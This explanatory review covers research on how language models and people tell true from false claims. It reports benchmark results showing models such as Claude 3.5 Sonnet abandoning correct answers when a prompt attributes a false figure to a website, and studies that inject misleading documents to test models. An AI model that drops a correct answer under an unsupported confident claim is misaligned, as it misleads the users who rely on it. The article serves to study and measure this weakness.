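# Low truth discernment in language models: misinformation and deference to confident claims

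## What truth discernment means, in people and in language models

Truth discernment is the tendency to treat true claims differently from false ones. A language model has little of it when false claims in its prompt change its answers about as much as true ones do. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many counties New York State has, and it correctly answers 62. The user then writes that a website gives the number as 72 and asks what the chatbot thinks now, and the chatbot switches to 72. The user's only evidence was that a website said so. The counties and numbers in this hypothetical example come from *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026), which used them to explain the problem to American chatbot users in a survey.

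A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and a chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. Training on a very large body of text stores facts in the model's numerical parameters, which is where the 62 came from. The model's context, or prompt, is everything it receives when it is used, including the question, the earlier conversation and any documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also distinguishes between knowledge from training and information that arrives when the model answers.

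Many chatbots also search the web. Software adds passages from the results to the context before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a model answer questions about events after its training and can correct things it learned wrongly, but it also fills the context with whatever the search finds. When the context contradicts what the model learned in training, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a factual question follows the statement "The capital of France is London."

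Conflicts of some kind are common in practice. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues, who found contradicting paragraphs in the web results for 57.2% of real questions. It also cites a 2025 result from Wang and colleagues, in which a model facing a conflict answered correctly 47.4% of the time.

No fixed rule handles these cases well, because a model that always keeps its stored answer can't correct an outdated one, while always deferring to the context would make it repeat any errors there. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* reviews research from 2021 that found models kept giving memorised facts when the context contradicted them. *ClashEval* (2024) found nearly the opposite in six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. They adopted wrong content from retrieved documents over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, though less often when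 the content was far from the truth. It is more useful for a model to change its answer when the change is an improvement. Psychologists who study misinformation had already developed a way to score something similar in people.

### Discernment in news readers

In the usual experiment, researchers show participants a mix of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers have found to be false, typically laid out like Facebook posts, and ask how accurate each one is. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pools these experiments and defines discernment as the mean accuracy rating of the true items minus that of the false ones. If a group gives true headlines an average of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and false headlines an average of 0.36, its discernment is 0.24.

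Discernment subtracts belief in false news from belief in true news because belief in false news alone is a poor guide. A reader who dismisses everything believes no falsehoods but learns nothing from the news. However, the difference doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Pfänder and Altay imagine a study A, in which participants accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and a study B, in which they accept 80% and 50%. Discernment is 30 percentage points in both, but the more common error is rejecting true news in study A and accepting false news in study B. Pfänder and Altay therefore add a second score, scepticism bias, which is the error rate on true items minus the error rate on false items. Study A scores +30 points (50 minus 20) and study B scores −30 (20 minus 50).

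### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory offers a more careful way to pull these two things apart. It grew out of the analysis of radar signals, as the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* recounts, and it suits any task in which someone has to sort two kinds of thing on unclear evidence. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022), in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, applied it to headlines. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how far apart true and false items lie in a reader's impression of their truth. The threshold, written $c$, is how true an item has to seem before the reader calls it true. Both come from two proportions, the share of true items the reader accepts ($H$, for hits) and the share of false items the reader accepts ($F$, for false alarms):

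$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A $d'$ of zero means the reader cannot tell true from false. The reader leans towards answering "false" when $c$ is positive and "true" when it is negative.

Now take two readers, Anna and Ben, who each judge 20 true and 20 false headlines.

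| Reader | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Ben | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Anna and Ben accept equally many false headlines, but for different reasons. Anna can barely tell true headlines from false ones. Ben can tell them apart, but he says "true" too readily, which is roughly what psychologists mean by truth bias. Advising them to be more careful would help Ben but do almost nothing for Anna. If both became stricter, with no change in sensitivity, until they accepted only about 22% of false headlines, then under the standard model Ben would still accept about 78% of true ones, while Anna would accept only about 30%.

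Real readers can combine modest sensitivity with a strict threshold. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 American Democrats and Republicans judge 80 political headlines. Participants judged 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones to be true (average $d'$ 0.52, average $c$ 0.38). In a second study, 222 people, most of them British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines and accepted 66% of the true ones and 24% of the false ones. In the political study, sensitivity and threshold, measured on one set of headlines, each helped predict how many false headlines a person would accept in a separate set.

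A further factor is whose side a claim favours. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, call it myside bias, and in signal-detection terms it amounts to a lower threshold for claims that fit one's views. This cleared up at least one argument. An earlier pair of studies had set lazy thinking against partisanship as rival explanations for belief in fake news, and had come down on the side of laziness. When Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the data, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking had higher sensitivity, and partisanship showed up in the threshold. Both explanations held, for different quantities. (Readers were also somewhat better at telling true from false among headlines that suited their politics.)

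Batailler and colleagues also point out that a reader who accepts whatever comes from a trusted outlet and rejects whatever comes from a distrusted one may do well as long as the outlets deserve that trust or distrust, but is no better at judging the content. Trust in a source therefore probably affects the reader's threshold for accepting a claim, which is a good reason to keep discernment about sources separate from discernment about truth.

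The plain difference in mean ratings has a flaw that signal detection exposes. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled readers who use a seven-point scale. They held the real separation between true and false items constant, at one standard deviation, and varied only how the readers used the scale:

- With readers who spread their ratings over the whole scale, the difference score came to 0.997.
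- With readers more reluctant to give high ratings, it rose to 1.184.
- With readers who gave mostly 1s and 7s, it reached 2.180.

Higham compares this to marking essays in Canada, where the average mark is about 70%, and then in Britain, where it is nearer 62%. His marks fell even though his opinion of the essays stayed the same. The three researchers recommend instead measuring the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random true item gets a higher rating than a random false one. This area varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

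The choice of measure affects whether a remedy appears to work. Some online games aim to "inoculate" players by exposing them to weak doses of manipulation. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, cite a reanalysis which found that such games only raised players' threshold for accepting claims, so that they rejected more true claims as well as more false ones. A later and larger reanalysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos did improve discrimination.

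### How well people do

The best single estimate of human discernment is from a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which covers 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, with a Cohen's $d$ of 1.12. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and is a different measure from the $d'$ above. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, this means that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. The difference was positive in 298 of the 303 estimates.

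People erred towards doubt, rating false headlines more accurately than true ones, though this effect was much smaller ($d = 0.32$). Participants were much more sceptical of news that went against their political side, but as far as the data show, they could tell true from false about equally well whether or not the news favoured their side.

Pfänder and Altay had every individual rating for 42,074 participants, and 79.92% of them had a positive discernment score. The averages therefore hide a minority, about one person in five, who scored zero or below. Individual ratings also partly address the objection from Higham and colleagues. Most of the studies supplied only mean ratings, so Pfänder and Altay could not compute $d'$ and $c$ for the main result, but where they could compute these signal-detection scores, their main findings held.

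The figure of 1.12 may overstate how well people discern truth. Asking people to rate accuracy draws their attention to it, and nobody asks them to do so when they scroll through a feed. The choice of headlines seems to me a bigger reason to doubt whether the figure generalises, since most of the false ones came from fact-checking sites and may have been easier to spot than typical falsehoods. Three of the papers instead scraped headlines automatically as outlets published them. Those papers (53 effect sizes, 10,170 participants, all in the United States) found lower discernment and a lean towards credulity, whereas the rest of the literature finds a lean towards scepticism.

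### From ratings to changed answers

Ashkinaze and colleagues apply the term "discernment" to language models but measure it differently. Their main score is based on how a model's answers change, not on asking it how accurate a statement is. They ask the model a question and record its answer (the prior), then present a claim, ask again, and record the new answer (the posterior). A model has truth discernment in this sense if it updates more on claims that bring its answer closer to the truth than on claims that do not.

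In an example from their survey, a chatbot answers that Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54. One source gives the number as 53 and another as 40. The chatbot should move more towards 53 than towards 40, although both are wrong. A study of news readers would classify both claims as false and count any belief in either as a mistake, whereas the model score counts the first as helpful because it is closer to the truth than the chatbot's original answer.

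A person's rating describes their judgement of a claim, while a model's update also depends on what the model would have answered beforehand. For example, the claim that New York has 62 counties deserves the highest possible rating from a human reader, but a model that already answers 62 has nothing to change, so its update is zero.

The human and model numbers cannot be compared directly. The 1.12 is in standard deviations and has no upper limit, while the main truth-discernment score in Learn2Discern, Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark, is a correlation and cannot exceed 1. Converting the units would not help much, because the tasks also differ. For a fair comparison, people and models would need to do the same task, either rating the same statements or revising their answers to the same questions.

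Some evidence from people suggests that truth discernment depends a great deal on the task. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans told true from false quite accurately when asked whether a piece of information was true. When they were asked whether they would share it, their sensitivity to truth was no longer significantly different from chance, even though they were able to tell the difference. The same could hold for a chatbot, which might mark "72 counties" as false in a quiz and still switch to 72 when a user mentions a website.

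## How truth discernment is measured in a model, and what thirteen models scored

Researchers were giving language models false documents years before anyone scored a model's truth discernment. In early tests, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in ordinary passages and found that models kept to their memorised answers. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happened because the swaps were crude, and that leading models readily accepted contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

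A test that uses only false documents can't tell a discerning model from one that ignores documents altogether. *ClashEval* therefore covered both directions. It counted how often a model adopted a document's answer when only the document was right, and how often it did so when only the model's own first answer was right. These are the results for five of its six models:

| Model | Adopted the document when only the document was right | Adopted the document when only the model was right | Difference (points) |
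|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 21.5 |

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 adopted the wrong document more than 60% of the time, but Claude Opus did so only about half as often. All five models followed correct documents more often than wrong ones, but this may not show discernment, because the two columns come from different questions. A model that gets a question wrong was probably less sure of its answer, and an unsure model may follow any document, true or false. A cleaner test would challenge the same first answer with both true and false claims.

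### One trial, step by step

Learn2Discern, which Ashkinaze and colleagues published in July 2026, does this with numbers. Each trial has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a question with a known numeric answer, $T$, and tell it to give a number and nothing else. Its reply is the prior, $P_1$.
2. They multiply $T$ by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim, $C$, and attribute the claim to one of 132 real news websites.
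3. They tell the model "[source] said the answer is [claim]. What do you think now?" and again ask for a bare number. This reply is the posterior, $P_2$.

About one claim in five has a factor of 1, which makes it true, and the rest are false by a known amount. The researchers paired websites and claims independently, so a respected newspaper was as likely as a fringe site to be paired with a tripled figure.

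The 4,248 questions come from five sets:

- **TriviaQA** (1,000 questions) is an existing set of trivia questions, cut down to those with numeric answers.
- **NumerSense** (1,000) tests everyday numerical facts, with a blank where the number belongs.
- **TREC** (248) consists of searches that real people typed. Three of the researchers looked up the answers by hand and reworded a few ambiguous queries.
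- **The General Social Survey set** (1,000) asks about American public opinion, for example what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973.
- **The World Bank set** (1,000) asks for national statistics, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984.

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the last two sets themselves because models may have seen the answers to well-known benchmarks in training. They left out questions whose answer is a date, since doubling a year like 1972 gives a nonsensical date, and they kept percentages between 0.05 and 99.95.

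Questions, websites and factors combine in more than 2.8 million ways. The researchers sampled 11,168 of these combinations and ran them on thirteen models, using the basic wording above and four variations, such as asking the model to reason step by step. This came to nearly 670,000 trials. Removing the roughly 5% of the data where software had probably misread the model's number hardly changed the scores.

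### From two answers to a score

Two quantities describe each trial. The update magnitude, $\Delta$, is how far the model moved, and the improvement, $I$, is how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's prior:

$$\Delta = |P_1 - P_2| \qquad I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

In the question about African countries, the correct answer is 54 and the model first answers 50, so its error is 4. If a website claims 108, that claim is off by 54, so its improvement is 4 − 54 = −50. If the model then answers 60, its update magnitude is 10, a small move toward a claim it should have ignored.

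The five factors would produce these claims for the same question and prior:

| Factor | Claim | Improvement | Update if the model adopts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 18 | −32 | 32 |
| ½ | 27 | −23 | 23 |
| 1 | 54 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 108 | −50 | 58 |
| 3 | 162 | −104 | 112 |

Truth discernment is the Spearman correlation between update magnitude, $\Delta$, and improvement, $I$. To compute it, one ranks all the trials by each quantity and correlates the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that moved to 54 when told 54, and otherwise stayed at 50, would have a positive score. A model that adopted all five claims would score −1 on this question, because it would move furthest for the worst claim.

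Ashkinaze and colleagues also report truth propensity, which compares trials in pairs. Both trials in a pair use the same question and websites in the same reliability group. The score is the probability that the model updates more on the claim with the greater improvement:

$$P(\Delta_1 > \Delta_2 \mid I_1 > I_2)$$

Ties count as half, so a model whose behavior doesn't depend on the truth scores 0.50. Truth propensity avoids the weakness in the comparison from *ClashEval* because both trials use the same question.

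The last measure, correct defence, covers only trials in which the prior was right and the claim was false. It is the share of those trials in which the model kept its answer:

$$1 - P(P_2 \neq P_1 \mid P_1 = T,\; C \neq T)$$

If the model had first answered 54 and a website said 108, only a second answer of 54 would count as a success.

### The thirteen models

| Model | Truth discernment | Truth propensity | Correct defence |
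|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
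| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues describe truth discernment across these models as near chance. That is fair for most of them, although eight score above zero by more than the margin of error and three score below zero. Even GPT-5's score of 0.22 is a weak relationship. Its square is about 0.05, so the available improvement accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the ranks of GPT-5's updates. In matched pairs, GPT-5 made the larger update on the better claim 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

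Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.25, which means it tended to change its answer most in response to the claims that would make that answer worst. One would expect this from a model that often adopts whatever number it receives. It also had the lowest correct defence, giving up 47% of its correct answers when a false claim contradicted them, compared with 8% for GPT-5.

The two measures can rank models differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the second-highest truth discernment but gave up 44% of its correct answers. GPT-4o had half of Qwen's truth discernment but gave up only 13% of its correct answers. A user who mostly asks questions the model already answers correctly would do better with GPT-4o.

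Across all models, correct defence was 0.720. It was still 0.706 with a tolerance of 5% of the true value, so rounding and other small adjustments don't explain the abandoned answers.

The scores in the table also appear to pool all five prompt wordings, since their margins of error for truth discernment are about ±0.008, whereas 11,168 trials per model would give about ±0.019. If so, each score averages a model's behaviour across several kinds of instruction, some of which told it how to weigh the claim.

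### Better and worse answers

Ashkinaze and colleagues also sorted every trial by whether the prior was right and what the model then did:

| Prior | What the model did | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept its answer | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned its answer | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |

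Models changed their answers in about half of the trials. When they changed an initially wrong answer, they moved it in the wrong direction slightly more often than in the right one. If we include the trials in which models abandoned a correct answer, claims made answers worse in 30.3% of trials and better in 21.3%.

These shares depend heavily on the mix of claims. Four in five claims were false, most of them by a factor of two or three, and real search results would presumably contain a larger share of accurate figures. A model that behaved the same way would then make more good updates and fewer bad ones. The 28.3% also makes performance look slightly better than it was. About a fifth of the trials with a correct prior had a true claim, so roughly 7 of those 28 points come from trials where the website confirmed the model's answer.

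False claims also produced some of the good updates. The prior was wrong in 63.5% of trials, and the claim was true in about a fifth of those (12.7% of all trials). Even if the models had moved towards every one of these true claims, more than 8 of the 21.3 points must have come from trials with false claims. In most of those trials, the claim was probably still nearer to the truth than the model's own guess. This can easily happen with a question about Angolan schools in 1984, where a model's guess might be several times too high.

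### Larger and newer models

Eight matched pairs of models show how the scores change with size and age. In each pair, a positive number means that the larger or newer model did better:

| Pair | Change in truth discernment | Change in correct defence |
|---|---|---|
| *Smaller to larger* | | |
| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
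| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| *Older to newer* | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.16 | +0.07 |

The evidence on age is more convincing than the evidence on size. All four newer models improved on both measures, and the gains in truth discernment were of similar size. On size, three of the four pairs are OpenAI models, and the only pair from another developer went the other way, with truth discernment falling from 0.16 in the smaller Qwen model to just below zero in the larger one. (The percentage gains in the paper are best ignored. One of them is 14,051%, because GPT-4o-mini's score was so close to zero.)

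Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that truth discernment depends partly on general reasoning, since a model that reasons better can more accurately check whether a claim fits what it knows. Newer models may also know more, which would make false claims easier to recognise. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Neither better reasoning nor more knowledge would obviously help a model judge which websites are reliable, and sensitivity to reliability was not consistently better in larger or newer models.

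### Accurate priors and good updates

Models made better use of claims on subjects they already knew well. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the accuracy of each model's priors on each question set, and the ratio of its updates towards the truth to its updates away from it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.58 across the 65 pairs of model and question set (thirteen models times five sets).

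Developers add web search largely to fill gaps in a chatbot's knowledge. If this pattern holds generally, a chatbot will handle search results worst where it most needs them. The gaps are uneven. The models' answers were 93% more accurate for countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, than for other countries, and 19% more accurate for questions about years after the arrival of the internet than for earlier ones.

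The arithmetic of the claims would, if anything, tend to produce the opposite pattern. When a model's guess is far off, even a claim that doubles the true figure may be an improvement, so a gullible model makes many good updates without having to tell good claims from bad ones. When its guess is already close, almost every false claim makes it worse. This makes it more likely that the correlation reflects a real ability to recognise good claims on familiar subjects.

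However, the 65 points are far from independent, because all thirteen models answered the same five sets of questions. If NumerSense has easy questions and also false claims that are easy to reject (a bird with six legs), it would contribute thirteen points that seem to support the finding. A better test would use more subjects, or compare questions of different difficulty within a subject.

### How much error discernment could remove

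To estimate what better discernment would be worth, Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a simulation on the recorded priors, claims and true answers. The simulated model moves some fraction of the way from its prior to the claim:

$$P_2 = P_1 + \alpha\,(C - P_1)$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is a trust weight between −1 and 1. At 0 the model ignores the claim, at 1 it adopts the claim, and below 0 it moves away from the claim. In the African example, the prior is 50 and the correct value is 54. With a trust weight of 0.5, a claim of 54 moves the answer to 52, which halves the error from 4 to 2. With the same weight, a claim of 108 moves the answer to 79, which is off by 25.

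The researchers ranked the claims by improvement and gave higher trust weights to the better ones, with a little random noise added. They varied the strength of this preference to produce 50 target correlations between trust weight and improvement, from −0.95 to 0.95, and compared the average error before and after the update for each. The higher the correlation, the more the update reduced the error. With a strong positive correlation, the model ended up closer to the truth on average than if it had never seen the claims, even though most of them were false.

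This supports the idea that discernment makes outside information useful, but we can't use the curve to estimate how much GPT-5 would gain by going from 0.22 to, say, 0.5. The simulation correlates improvement with the *fraction* of the distance moved, while the benchmark uses the distance itself. A model that goes half of the way from 50 to 54 moves by 2, while one that goes a tenth of the way from 50 to 108 moves by 5.8, which is a larger update even though it shows much less trust.

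Simulated and real models also behave differently when they score near zero. A simulated model with no discernment has trust weights close to zero, so it practically ignores every claim, but real models with scores near zero often changed their answers, sometimes drastically. The simulation also makes a highly discerning model move away from bad claims, which can make its answer worse. For example, a model that starts at 50 and gives a claim of 108 a weight of −0.5 ends up at 21, which is much worse than staying at 50.

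### Other tests, and newer models

Learn2Discern tested no model newer than GPT-5, so its scores provide little evidence about the models people use now. Several later studies offer some evidence about newer models, though none calculates the same score. They also suggest that the result depends heavily on whether a model can recognise the right answer when shown it.

The study closest in design is *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), which used multiple-choice questions with four options. After the model answered, a follow-up message from the user suggested a wrong option if the answer was right, or the right option if it was wrong. The study's selectivity score is the share of correct suggestions the model accepted minus the share of right answers it dropped after a wrong suggestion.

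All seven commercial and open models whose published logs were analysed had positive selectivity, from 13.4 points for Mistral 7B to 71.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted 79.9% of the correct suggestions and dropped 8.3% of its right answers, although it scored only 0.08 for truth discernment. Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.09 on Learn2Discern) scored 54.3 points for selectivity, and GPT-4o-mini (0.00) scored 27.7.

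Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Like *ClashEval*, selectivity compares questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, so it also reflects the model's confidence in its first answer. The questions probably matter too. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra on a list, but very few people would recognise Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, and the same is likely true of models. Selectivity isn't always positive. Of the three small models that Nee and colleagues ran themselves, SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion, right or wrong, for a selectivity of zero, and Gemma3-4B scored −14.1 points.

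Models seem to discern truth best when they can check an answer by working it out. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules that determine which versions of a software package are compatible. On 61 of its hardest items, a hesitant but correct hint ("I think the answer is...") raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet model from 67% to 97%. An equally hesitant false hint typically changed no more than two answers, so the model was not simply deferring to hints.

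Models did worse on medical questions in *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,932 multiple-choice questions. Adding one plausible false claim in support of a wrong option made the models lose, on average, 51.5% of the answers they had previously got right. GPT-5.4, with a medium amount of reasoning, lost 36.1%. In the terms of Learn2Discern, that is a correct defence of about 0.64, well below the 0.92 of the older GPT-5. The most likely reason is that the false claims were harder to reject, since believable medical reasoning is more persuasive than a bare number two or three times too large. Knowing more medicine wasn't enough to prevent this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning had the best accuracy on the original questions but lost 65.0% of its correct answers.

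The models did much better when the prompt included a true statement supporting the right option along with false ones supporting all the others. They then lost 18.7% of their correct answers on average, and the stronger commercial models lost less than 10%. On one especially hard set of questions, average accuracy rose from 48.7% without any added claims to 56.3% with the mixture, so the models must have used some of the true statements to correct mistakes, rather than only sticking to answers they already had right. Zhou and colleagues thus found that models often misled by a single false claim could still discern fairly well between competing claims.

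*Choosing a Side is not Enough* tests slightly newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It began with 150 university-level questions in psychology, economics and health and kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that all five models could reliably answer. When the researchers added an encyclopedia-style article that argued for the wrong answer, the models gave that answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. On FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false documents contradict common sense, the models mostly kept their correct answers.

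That experiment used only false documents. A second one asked the models to do writing tasks based on a document, and it included both true and false documents. The models objected to the true documents much less often and were much more willing to do the tasks based on them. This is a form of truth discernment, and it weakened as the falsehoods became more believable. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

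*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested the most recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model gave the probability that a statement was true before and after it received one new sentence, which human annotators had already marked as making the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. In all 15 configurations tested, the probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, so the models respond to what a piece of evidence implies. But the sentences described imagined situations, and a model could not check whether they were true. The study therefore doesn't show whether these models would respond less to a false claim than to a true one.

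## Whether the measure and its standard are sound

Most models scored near zero on Learn2Discern, which suggests that they can't tell helpful claims from harmful ones. But the score might not measure discernment, and even if it does, it might be unreasonable to expect a model to move only towards the truth.

### A model that believes everything

A simple way to test a score is to calculate it for a model whose behaviour we already know. A completely credulous model would adopt every claim it receives. It would have no discernment, so it should score equally badly on every question. The table uses the earlier example of the number of countries in Africa (54), with the credulous model first answering 50 in one case and 200 in the other.

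| Claim | Improvement from 50 | Update from 50 | Improvement from 200 | Update from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −32 | 32 | +110 | 182 |
| 27 | −23 | 23 | +119 | 173 |
| 54 | +4 | 4 | +146 | 146 |
| 108 | −50 | 58 | +92 | 92 |
| 162 | −104 | 112 | +38 | 38 |
| *Truth discernment* | −1 | | 0.6 | |
| *Truth propensity* | 0 | | 0.7 | |

The credulous model gets the worst possible score on both measures when it starts from 50, but it beats every real model in the benchmark when it starts from 200, even though it treats the claims the same way. This is because all five claims are improvements on 200, and the least helpful one (162) is also the closest to 200, so it produces the smallest update.

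Ignorance doesn't always raise a credulous model's score. If its first answer is 5, which is far too low, truth discernment is −0.6 and truth propensity is 0.3. On a single question with these five factors, a credulous model scores above zero only if its first answer is more than about 1.75 times the true figure. But Learn2Discern ranks trials from all questions together, which can raise the score further. The ten trials in the table give a truth discernment of 0.53 when ranked together, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.

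The score also ignores how far a model moves overall. A model that moved only 1% of the way towards every claim would get the same scores as the credulous one, because its updates would rank in the same order. If it had answered 50 and was then told 162, it would change its answer to 51.12, which does very little harm.

### What this means for the real scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B gave up similar shares of their correct answers (47% and 44%), so they were probably about equally credulous, yet their truth discernment scores were −0.25 and 0.16. This could happen if Claude usually started close to the truth while Qwen often started far above it.

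This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues. It would also explain why the larger Qwen2.5-14B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model abandoned correct answers about as often (46%), but its first answers were presumably more accurate, which lowers a credulous model's score. Alternatively, Qwen2.5-7B may really have been better at judging claims on the questions it got wrong. Comparing the models on trials where their first answers were off by similar amounts would help settle this. GPT-5's top ranking is more secure because it also kept 92% of its correct answers, which a credulous model could not do.

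Correct defence doesn't have this flaw. A credulous model scores zero on it, however accurate it is otherwise. But a model that ignores everything it is told scores a perfect 1, so a high score may only mean that the model rarely changes its answers. The two measures are more informative together than alone.

A better score could use the trust weight from Ashkinaze and colleagues' simulation, which is how far a model moves toward a claim as a share of the distance to it. The credulous model has a trust weight of 1 for every claim, whether it starts from 50 or 200. Because this weight doesn't vary with improvement, a score based on it would correctly find no discernment in either case.

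Researchers who study how people take advice call this quantity the "weight of advice". It can become extreme when the advice is close to the person's first answer. Someone who says 50, hears 54 and then says 60 has a weight of 2.5, despite moving by only 10. One analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this by leaving out rounds where the advice was less than five units from the first estimate and limiting the weights to between 0 and 1. Learn2Discern would need a relative cut-off instead, because a difference of five is large for the number of legs on an animal but negligible for the population of a country.

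### Mostly false claims, and only numbers

Four in five claims in Learn2Discern are false, but models have no way to detect this proportion. If figures from news websites are usually about right in everyday use, a model that usually accepts them would serve people well but score badly on Learn2Discern.

The benchmark pairs websites with claims independently, so a website's good reputation is also no evidence that its claim is true. A model that trusted respected newspapers more would do well on source discernment, but its truth discernment wouldn't improve, and it would abandon correct answers whenever the benchmark paired such a newspaper with a false figure. In the real world, trusting respected newspapers more would usually make its answers more accurate.

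All the answers are numbers, because the score depends on the distances between the claim, the prior and the truth. Many important false claims have no such distances. For example, there is no halfway point between saying that a vaccine causes a disease and saying that it doesn't. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated measure of similarity in meaning could extend the method to other kinds of answer.

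Even for numbers, the choice of distance matters. A third of the true figure and three times the true figure are equally wrong as ratios, but as differences from 54 they are off by 36 and 108. This is why the credulous model got opposite results from first answers of 5 and 200. If we measured both errors and updates as ratios, the model would score 0 from either first answer, but still −0.95 from 50. Ratios would therefore remove the difference between high and low guesses, but not the penalty for knowing the answer. They would also put questions on a common scale. With raw differences, a 1% change to an estimate of 10 million people is an update of 100,000, which ranks above any plausible change to an estimate of how many legs a bird has.

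Because the benchmark accepts only a number, a model also can't express doubt, such as by answering 54 but noting that one website gives 108. If the model keeps its answer of 54 but goes from nearly certain to barely convinced, the benchmark records no update.

### Should a model answer for what it could not know?

A better formula could fix some of these problems with the calculation. A more basic objection is that truth is the wrong standard for judging an update.

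The argument begins with the common view that we should judge decisions by the evidence available at the time. A doctor who prescribes the recommended drug hasn't made a mistake if the patient turns out to have an allergy that nobody could have known about. A language model's evidence is also limited to the claim, whatever the prompt says about its source, and what the model learned in training. Nothing in the prompt marks the claim as true or false. Researchers can calculate improvement only because they have the right answer, which the model may not have.

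Some false claims come with good evidence, such as a misprint in a reliable almanac, and some true claims come with none. It can therefore be reasonable for a model to move towards a false claim or ignore a true one. Truth discernment counts some of these reasonable responses as failures, and counts some lucky moves towards unsupported true claims as successes.

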